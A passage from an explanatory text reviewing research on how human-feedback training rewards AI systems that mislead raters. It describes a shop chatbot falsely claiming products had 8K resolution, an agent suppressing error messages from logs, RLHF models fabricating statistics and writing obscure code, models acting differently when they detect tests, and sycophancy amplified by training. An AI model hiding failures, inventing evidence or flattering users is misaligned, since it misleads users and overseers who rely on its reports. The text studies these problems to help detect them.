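Aggregate monitoring could reveal harms too rare for raters to see. A developer could give each of two answer styles to half the users at random and compare how often serious harm followed. If it followed 1 in 10,000 conversations with one style and 1 in 5,000 with the other, then 50 million conversations per style would produce about 5,000 and 10,000 cases, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The same comparison could detect harms too small to notice in one answer, provided they add up to something measurable, such as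 missed medical appointments.

Finding out what happened after a conversation is difficult. A hospital that treats a seizure doesn't normally record which version of a chatbot the patient had used. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks are easier to count, but they are also human verdicts, and users' clicks had favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Randomly assigning users to models also misses harms that spread to everyone. People who never bought a spray can were affected by the same ozone loss as people who did, so comparing the two groups would have shown no effect of CFCs. A difference in total harm between the groups doesn't identify which answers caused it, so it is more useful for choosing between models than for labelling training examples.

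### Verdicts before and after the outcome

Even if a harm is large and common, a rater who gives a verdict straight away has to predict it, and the prediction may depend on the reply under review. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are after the conversation

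hindsight value = average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are according to a model of the world that the conversation doesn't influence

Suppose, using invented numbers for reply A, that stopping the tablets is worth 1 to the user if no seizure follows and −10 if one does. The true risk of a seizure is 30 percent, but the reply leaves the rater thinking it is 2 percent. The foresight value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78. If the model of the world estimates the risk correctly, the hindsight value is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−10) = −2.3. A policy trained on foresight can score better either by improving the outcome or by making people more optimistic about it.

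Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a verdict. The policy replies, the user decides what to do, and a language model serving as the "world model" describes what happens next. The description can be wrong, but the policy no longer gains anything by raising false hopes, because the outcome the evaluator sees doesn't depend on what the policy led people to expect.

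They tested this mainly in an imaginary shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, some of which the listing leaves unspecified. The customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
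- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 therefore gets 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training. They used two training methods: PPO, which trains the policy against a reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. To compare satisfaction with utility, they converted ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

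| Training method | Evaluator's verdict | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As the chatbots trained on immediate verdicts, customer satisfaction rose and utility fell. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet their ratings were almost perfect. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. This is also a case of hiding the facts from an evaluator, but the chatbot was rewarded for the false claim because customers gave their verdicts immediately. The same pattern appeared when the chatbots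 recommended restaurants and online courses.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their trained chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Participants chose what to ask, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

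| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a developer who used only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts, the researchers found no significant correlation between participants' first ratings and how well they had done.

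This is good evidence that the timing of a verdict can matter a great deal, at least in a setting designed to expose the problem. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises. The training used simulated raters and small models, and the human participants were not spending their own money on televisions they would keep. A shopper's mistake is also unusually easy to detect, because a single fact about the product reveals it, and the researchers had that fact in a table.

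A world model would need medical knowledge to simulate the outcomes of medical advice. Liang and colleagues found that a less accurate world model, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot itself, still produced a positive utility of 0.12 with PPO. This supports their claim that independence from the policy's answers is valuable even when the simulation is imperfect. But independence can't make up for a fact missing from the world model. A simulation based on the experts' theory of 1975 would have predicted no harm from putting a baby to sleep on its front.

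Evaluators could also miss rare harms. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would include the extra serious harm in only 1 of 10,000 conversations, so an evaluator who saw one simulated outcome per conversation would almost always see a good one. The simulator would need to report the risk, or deliberately show the bad outcome with its probability.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, as the simulation covers more future steps, a suitably consistent evaluator's preferences get arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees the whole future. The proof relies on discounting, which multiplies the weight of each successive step by a factor γ below 1. With N steps of hindsight, a share γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value may still lie beyond the end of the simulation. If N is 20, that share is about 11 percent when γ is 0.9, and about 81 percent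 when γ is 0.99 and later events matter nearly as much as early ones. If each step is one day, a 20-step simulation would end just before a seizure that occurs three weeks after the reply.

### Losses that people do not notice

Instead of simulating the future, a developer could ask users later how things went. Delayed ratings would work well in the television case. But they require the user to notice the loss and connect it with the chatbot. The person who blames a seizure on bad luck might still rate reply A highly a month later.

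People can misjudge an effect even right after experiencing it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR had 16 software developers work through 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have since improved enough that the slowdown may no longer occur, but the developers' mistake shows that a delayed rating can be unreliable.

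Learning is especially easy to misjudge. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that gave answers freely, some with a tutor version that gave hints, and others without AI. All then took a test without AI.

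KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No better |

Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The researchers assigned classrooms at random, which is good evidence that the chatbot caused the lower test scores. The comparison between the two versions is harder to interpret because the tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, so its advantage may have come from making fewer mistakes as well as from withholding answers.

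Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Their mistake is understandable because they probably knew more mathematics after the sessions than before. On the temporal account of harm, they were therefore not harmed. They were worse off only relative to what they would have learned by practising alone, which no student could observe. Students would have rated the chatbot favourably at the end of practice, and might have done so even after the test. The researchers could detect the loss because they had test scores from a comparison group.

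Something similar can happen to adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the other group. The study covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviewed earlier evidence and found that overdependence on chatbots can impair memory, and that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning, but cautions that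 a single study can't establish how much harm this does.

People may also lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

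Neither the doctors nor their patients could see this drop in adenoma detection. A missed adenoma gives no sign at the time, and any cancer would appear years later. A doctor who examined 50 patients would find adenomas in about 11 of them instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Only pooling the records of many examinations made the drop visible.

It is less clear that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. For example, the doctors may have been busier, since the centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The drop also matters only when doctors work without the AI. If the system is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors used to find alone, patients may be better off overall.

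Dependence on chatbots for company is even harder to measure because it has no equivalent of a test score. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one made people lonelier than not using one.

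Ratings collected after the user has seen the result can correct an over-optimistic prediction. For losses that users don't notice, developers need an independent measurement and a comparison with people who didn't use the system. By the time the results arrive, a newer model has often replaced the one people used.

### Air that slowly impairs judgement

All these remedies assume that someone can still assess the results competently. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails because the atmosphere slowly impairs people's judgement. Since people think about as clearly each day as they did the day before, a rater asked whether today's air is harmful would compare it with yesterday's and see no problem, just as the torturers' victim can't tell one setting from the next. People also become less able to recognise the harm as it continues.

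Delaying the ratings would make them less reliable, since the raters would be more impaired by then. Comparing groups of people wouldn't help if everyone breathed the same air. A simulation of the next ten years might show people going about their lives and saying they feel well, which might reassure an evaluator whose judgement was already poor.

A fixed measurement would do better. If people had taken the same reasoning test every year since before the air changed, the falling scores would show the damage even though no two consecutive years felt different. People could also ask the kind of truthful reporter that Christiano and colleagues hope to build whether breathing this air will lower their scores next year. That is a plain question about the near future, so it fits their idea of narrow elicitation. But somebody has to think of asking it, and understand why the answer matters, while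 their judgement is still good enough.

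## Evaluators who are deceived about the facts

Some raters want exactly what the developer wants and still approve of bad outcomes because they are wrong about what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from joint work with DeepMind, in which a person trained simulated robots by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the one closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

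The systems began by acting at random, and some of the robot's movements probably put the hand in front of the object by chance. If the evaluators mistook those clips for grasps, their choices made such movements more frequent. The robot could have learned the behavior this way without aiming to fool anyone.

The evaluators wanted the robot hand to grasp the object, and they would have changed their verdict if they had seen it from the side. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This was enough because the evaluators lacked only one fact, the distance between the hand and the object, and because someone had noticed the trick. Evaluators of an AI agent that works with files and websites may lack many more facts and have no reason to suspect that they do.

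### True returns and judged returns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of such cases. It concerns raters under partial observation, who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest with what they believe. The theory uses three quantities:

- G(s), the true return, measures how good a course of events s is.
- B(s′ given o) is the probability that the rater assigns to a course of events s′ after observing o.
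- G-obs(s), the judged return, is the average of G over everything the rater thinks may have happened.

If o is what the rater observes when s happens, then

G-obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ given o) × G(s′)

The same G appears in both returns, so the theory assumes that the rater's values are correct and that only the rater's beliefs can be wrong. Lang and colleagues then suppose that raters choose between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with judged returns as the scores. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices learns the judged return. Training a policy against that reward model raises the average judged return, whether or not the true return rises.

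The rater can err in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G-obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G-obs(s))

### An installation that fails silently

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a few characters to its command.

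Suppose a failed CUDA installation is worth −5 and an unchanged computer is worth 0. If the log shows the error, the rater gives the failure its true value of −5. If the agent suppresses the message, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the rater might think there is a 90 percent chance that the agent never tried and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure. The judged return is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding the error raises the judged return by 4.5 points but leaves the computer in the same state.

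A hidden failure is usually worse than a visible one, because nobody knows to repair it. Suppose it is worth −6, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, and half of all attempts succeed. The drivers add 1 point in every case. With the same rater, the averages are:

| What the agent does | True return | Judged return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs only the drivers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
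| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

Training on this rater's verdicts selects the policy that hides errors, and would do so until the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5 in 6. Lang and colleagues also trained small reward models on simulated choices for this task, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where their formula predicted.

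A policy can also earn credit for work it never did. In another task, the agent is supposed to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and the log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully. Success is worth 5 and a visible failure −1. If the rater thinks a silent log means success with 90 percent probability, silence scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that tries to install NumPy and succeeds half the time averages 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75, while an agent that never tries gets 4.5 every time, so training selects the agent that never tries.

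### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy can have relative to a reference policy. It shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average judged return are both higher than the reference's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. "Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically produces false beliefs because they serve some goal other than the truth, and does not imply an intention to deceive.

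Hiding errors in the table is deceptive inflation. Overjustification can arise when raters are too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is then to install the drivers and stop, which has a true return of 1. But a rater who is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure scores this policy at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying CUDA and showing the errors has a true and judged return of −2.5, so training selects that policy. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, and the log shows that it is hiding nothing. More suspicion removes the incentive to hide errors, but here it lowers the user's true return from 1 to −2.5.

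Theorem 4.5 states that if training selects a policy that is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any truly best policy that does not have the highest judged return. The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater observes, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy with the highest possible judged return.

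The proof uses the fact that, for any course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the judged return minus the true return. The same holds for a policy's averages. Compared with the truly best policy, the selected policy has a higher judged return and a lower true return, so the difference between the two returns is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher or its underestimation error lower. Higher overestimation error combined with the higher judged return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error combined with the lower true return is overjustification.

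### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not apply when the truly best policy also looks best, which happens in the table once the rater's suspicion exceeds 83 percent. It also does not apply to the simplest version of the example, where a hidden failure is no worse than a visible one. In that version, the policy that hides errors ties for truly best, although it still meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

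If observations are partly random, for instance because lines are sometimes missing from the log, Lang and colleagues cannot show that ordinary RLHF learns exactly the judged return. Real training also stops short of the best possible policy. But the argument from the two errors doesn't depend on learning the judged return exactly or reaching the best policy, because any policy that looks better than another but is worse must show one of the two faults relative to it.

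A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would get the average right. This rater would know that the agent always tries CUDA and always hides errors, and so would read a silent log as a failure. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the rater's knowledge would soon be out of date.

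Their model also leaves out agents that report on their own work. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing. Chatbots and agents routinely tell users how a task went, so they can create false beliefs more directly than by keeping a message out of a log.

Lang and colleagues show with other small examples that a policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available. Finding that raters overestimate a policy is a reason to examine it, but does not prove that a better one exists.

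### Correcting for what raters cannot see

Raters cannot always solve the problem by voting differently. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions in which no pattern of votes leads training to select the best one, c. Action c usually ends in a result that looks the same as the result of a worse action, b, but occasionally ends in the visibly different result of action a. Training selects b if raters favour the appearance that b and c share, because b produces it every time, and selects a if they favour the other appearance.

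A developer who knows what raters believe can correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. The corrected method looks for values that would explain the raters' choices given their beliefs, whereas ordinary RLHF assumes they saw everything. Suppose the developer knows that a rater scores a silent log at −0.5, values an unchanged computer at 0, and thinks a silent log has a 10 percent chance of hiding a failure. The rater must then value a hidden failure at −0.5 / 0.1 = −5.

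Lang and colleagues compared the two methods in four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF selected a worse policy in all four. The corrected method found the truly best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

Inferring values from raters' choices can fail because different values may explain the same choices. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' choices depend only on the average value of these two outcomes. If a rater thinks the two are equally likely, values of 10 for both fit the choices as well as 100 for success with errors suppressed and −80 for success without. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors. More generally, Theorem 5.2 shows that, apart from a constant, two sets of values are indistinguishable if their difference averages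 to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation.

In the NumPy task no such ambiguity remains, and the corrected method can recover the true values. In such cases, Theorem 5.4 guarantees that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. But the developer still needs a good estimate of those beliefs, which vary between people. For reply A, the developer would have to know how likely each rater thinks a seizure is for someone who stops their epilepsy tablets. A developer who knows raters' mistakes in such detail might do better to correct those mistakes before asking for a verdict.

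Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters a full view of some cases and a cheaper, partial view of the rest. Raters could also question the model about what they can't see, but this would work only if the model answered truthfully, since a model that simulated human answers would only repeat what the raters already believe.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The raters in this theory are simulated, but Wen and colleagues tested real people on two tasks where the researchers could establish the correct answer. In the question-answering task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a given problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

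Wen and colleagues used small models as policies, Llama-2-7B for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for writing programs. They trained the question-answering policy twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers. The other was specific to the task and was trained on people's judgements of answers presented with arguments.

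The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a substitute. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The substitute rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

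The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who judged badly or carelessly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

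| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a difference in problems can't explain the change in that row.

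Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people do not explain the results either. The evaluators also kept trying, since they used the full three minutes for answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

The trained question-answering model made up evidence that evaluators found more convincing, including statistics, and picked out quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, which made the evaluator certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the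 full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading.

They then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. It scored 0.993 there, where 0.5 is chance. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. A likely reason is that a sleeper agent has learned to switch between sound and flawed code, while a small model that writes a faulty program may have no internal sign of the fault.

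### Stories the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the reward models in the question-answering task scored answers and arguments about a story without being given the story. Their scores could therefore reflect how good an argument sounded, but not whether the answer was right. Wen and colleagues' own summary of their training data lists the question and the answer options but not the story.

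The policy did see the beginning of the story, but the code cut its prompt to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86 to 89 percent of cases they did not. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to reward it. Chandna and colleagues also reran the original training and, like Wen and colleagues, found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

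They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain all of the original result.

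This replication covered only the Chatbot Arena reward, and nobody repeated the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment has a milder version of the fault. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

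In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they meant the reward models to be flawed. They argue that withholding the passage imitates realistic supervision, because people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they never rewarded deception directly. But their paper presented the method as a standard form of RLHF and did not mention the missing passages. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally show the reward model the passage.

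The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but better evidence about what happens when the judge can't see the facts. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of partial observation, and training improved the arguments but not the answers, much as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict. Those arguments then misled people who had the story but only three minutes to consult it. When the reward model was given the story, answering correctly became the easier way to earn a reward.

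The programming results hold up better, though the researchers wrote the reward themselves. The reward imitated evaluators who run a few easy tests, and real evaluators who did the same were then misled. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, a risk related to the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues (2024) found in simulations.

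### From wrong answers to harmful ones

These experiments measured correctness rather than harm. A wrong answer about a short story harms nobody, and a program may fail a test because of a bug that no user's data would ever trigger. Evaluators approved 47.9 percent of the wrong programs, so that figure is not an estimate of how often people approve harmful outputs.

The mechanism applies to judgments of harm more readily than the numbers do, because G in the theory can stand for a user's welfare as well as for a working computer. Raters who judge harm often have less evidence than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who could look up the passage or run the program. A rater who reads reply A cannot look up whether this user will have a seizure.

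Hiding a failure can also turn it into a serious harm. Suppose an AI agent orders a user's epilepsy tablets, and an order fails. If the agent reports the failure, the user has to phone the pharmacy, a loss of 1 point. If it doesn't, they may run out of tablets and have a seizure, an average loss of 100 points. In most cases where the log is silent, no order was due. A rater who thinks that 0.5 percent of silent logs conceal a failed order gives a silent log −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a reported failure, so training favours silence. Each hidden failure leaves the user 99 points worse off than a reported one, which is also the harm under Richens and colleagues' formula if reporting the failure is the default action.

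In this example, hiding stops being worthwhile once the rater's suspicion exceeds 1 percent, compared with 83 percent in the CUDA task. A rater's suspicion deters hiding more effectively when the stakes are higher, but only if the rater knows how bad the hidden outcome would be and gives it full weight. Someone who has read a hundred uneventful logs may treat a 1 percent risk as zero.

Deception about harm may also be less common than these tasks suggest. In the question-answering experiment, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, so it could improve its score only by arguing more convincingly. A chatbot that can identify the danger of stopping epilepsy tablets can write reply B. If raters have a neurologist's note beside the two replies, reply B will also score higher, and training will not favour the misleading one. Training favours deception when honest replies score worse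 with the raters or are beyond the model's abilities.

### Failures missing from laboratories' reports

Developers now look for such omissions in their own models. OpenAI built a simple monitor for o1, an early model that reasons in writing before it answers. The monitor searched this reasoning for cases where o1 knowingly gave users false information or left out something crucial. In a post about *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which they say shows that the model sometimes did this.

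Leaving out something crucial can give the user a false belief, just as suppressing the error message can in the installation example. But finding such omissions does not show that raters rewarded them. Training may have rewarded finished tasks regardless of what the model told users about them.

Tests may make models look more candid than they are in use. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the developer, much like a rater with an incomplete log, has to judge it on partial information.

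Developers can read a model's reasoning to learn what its final answer leaves out. But Google reported in October 2026 that penalising shortcuts in written reasoning can make a model mention them less often, which does not show that it takes fewer of them.

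## Raters who reward agreement

A rater who saw a neurologist's note beside replies A and B would know that stopping epilepsy tablets suddenly can bring the seizures back. Some raters might still choose reply A because it agrees with the user, who is proud of a year without seizures and would be disappointed by reply B. More evidence would not change these raters' verdict, because they already have the facts right.

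### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Researchers call a model's tendency to take the user's side sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, want or think of themselves when a good answer would correct them, add a caveat or push back. The definition has to exclude appropriate agreement to be useful, because users are often right. Suppose the person with epilepsy says that a year without seizures is good news and that it is therefore safe to stop the tablets. A good reply could accurately agree with the first claim while disputing the second. A model that agreed it was safe to stop would be sycophantic.

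A reply can be sycophantic while contradicting what the user wrote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy because the model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with the user's literal claim. It is harder to check than agreement about facts, because nobody can look up whether someone was right to leave a sibling off a guest list.

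To measure inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a language model as a grader. It starts from a label for the user's claim, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and scores the response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader flags responses that fail to challenge a claim that needs correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts separately as inappropriate pushback. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three of the researchers 92 percent of the time.

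The measure is only as accurate as the labels for the claims. If a parent in 1975 had correctly said, against the standard advice, that babies should sleep on their backs, a grader using expert opinion would have flagged a chatbot that agreed.

Cheng and colleagues count how often a model explicitly endorses what the user did or plans to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measure the share of a chatbot's arguments that support what the user was already inclined to do. Both measures can include warranted agreement, so a high score on either is not by itself evidence that users got bad advice.

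### How training turns a mild preference into a habit

Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants. Some of their tests added a hint to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", with a wrong answer in place of X. Others asked the model whether it was sure of its first answer. They also found in human preference data that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

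That finding made RLHF a suspect, but it did not explain how training could make a model more sycophantic than it was before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the missing step. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's reward, and let k be the optimisation pressure, which is 1/β in the training rule described earlier. For the best possible policy under that rule,

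change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, e^(k × r)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(k × r) over the starting model's answers, and the covariance is calculated over the same answers. Training increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(k × r) than the others.

Suppose that 30 percent of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and the pressure is 2:

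| Answer | Share before | Reward | Weight e^(2r) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

Here Z is 2.22 + 1.90 = 4.12, and the covariance is 2.22 − 0.30 × 4.12 = 0.98. Dividing the covariance by Z gives about 0.24, so the share of answers that agree with the false belief rises from 30 to 54 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.5 means that only 62 of 100 raters preferred the agreeing answer. This mild preference makes the model agree with the false belief more often than it corrects it.

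The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same training would have raised the share to 2.7 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge barely changes, which holds at moderate pressure. At a pressure of 50, which corresponds to InstructGPT's β of 0.02, both models would agree almost every time under the formula, although real training stops far short of that limit.

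Training can increase sycophancy even when correction scores higher on average, so comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose that all correcting answers score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2. At a pressure of 0.5, training lowers their share from 30 to 28 percent. At a pressure of 2, it raises their share to 50 percent, because the weights grow exponentially and the few charming answers dominate. A developer who stopped early would see sycophancy falling and might expect more training to reduce it further.

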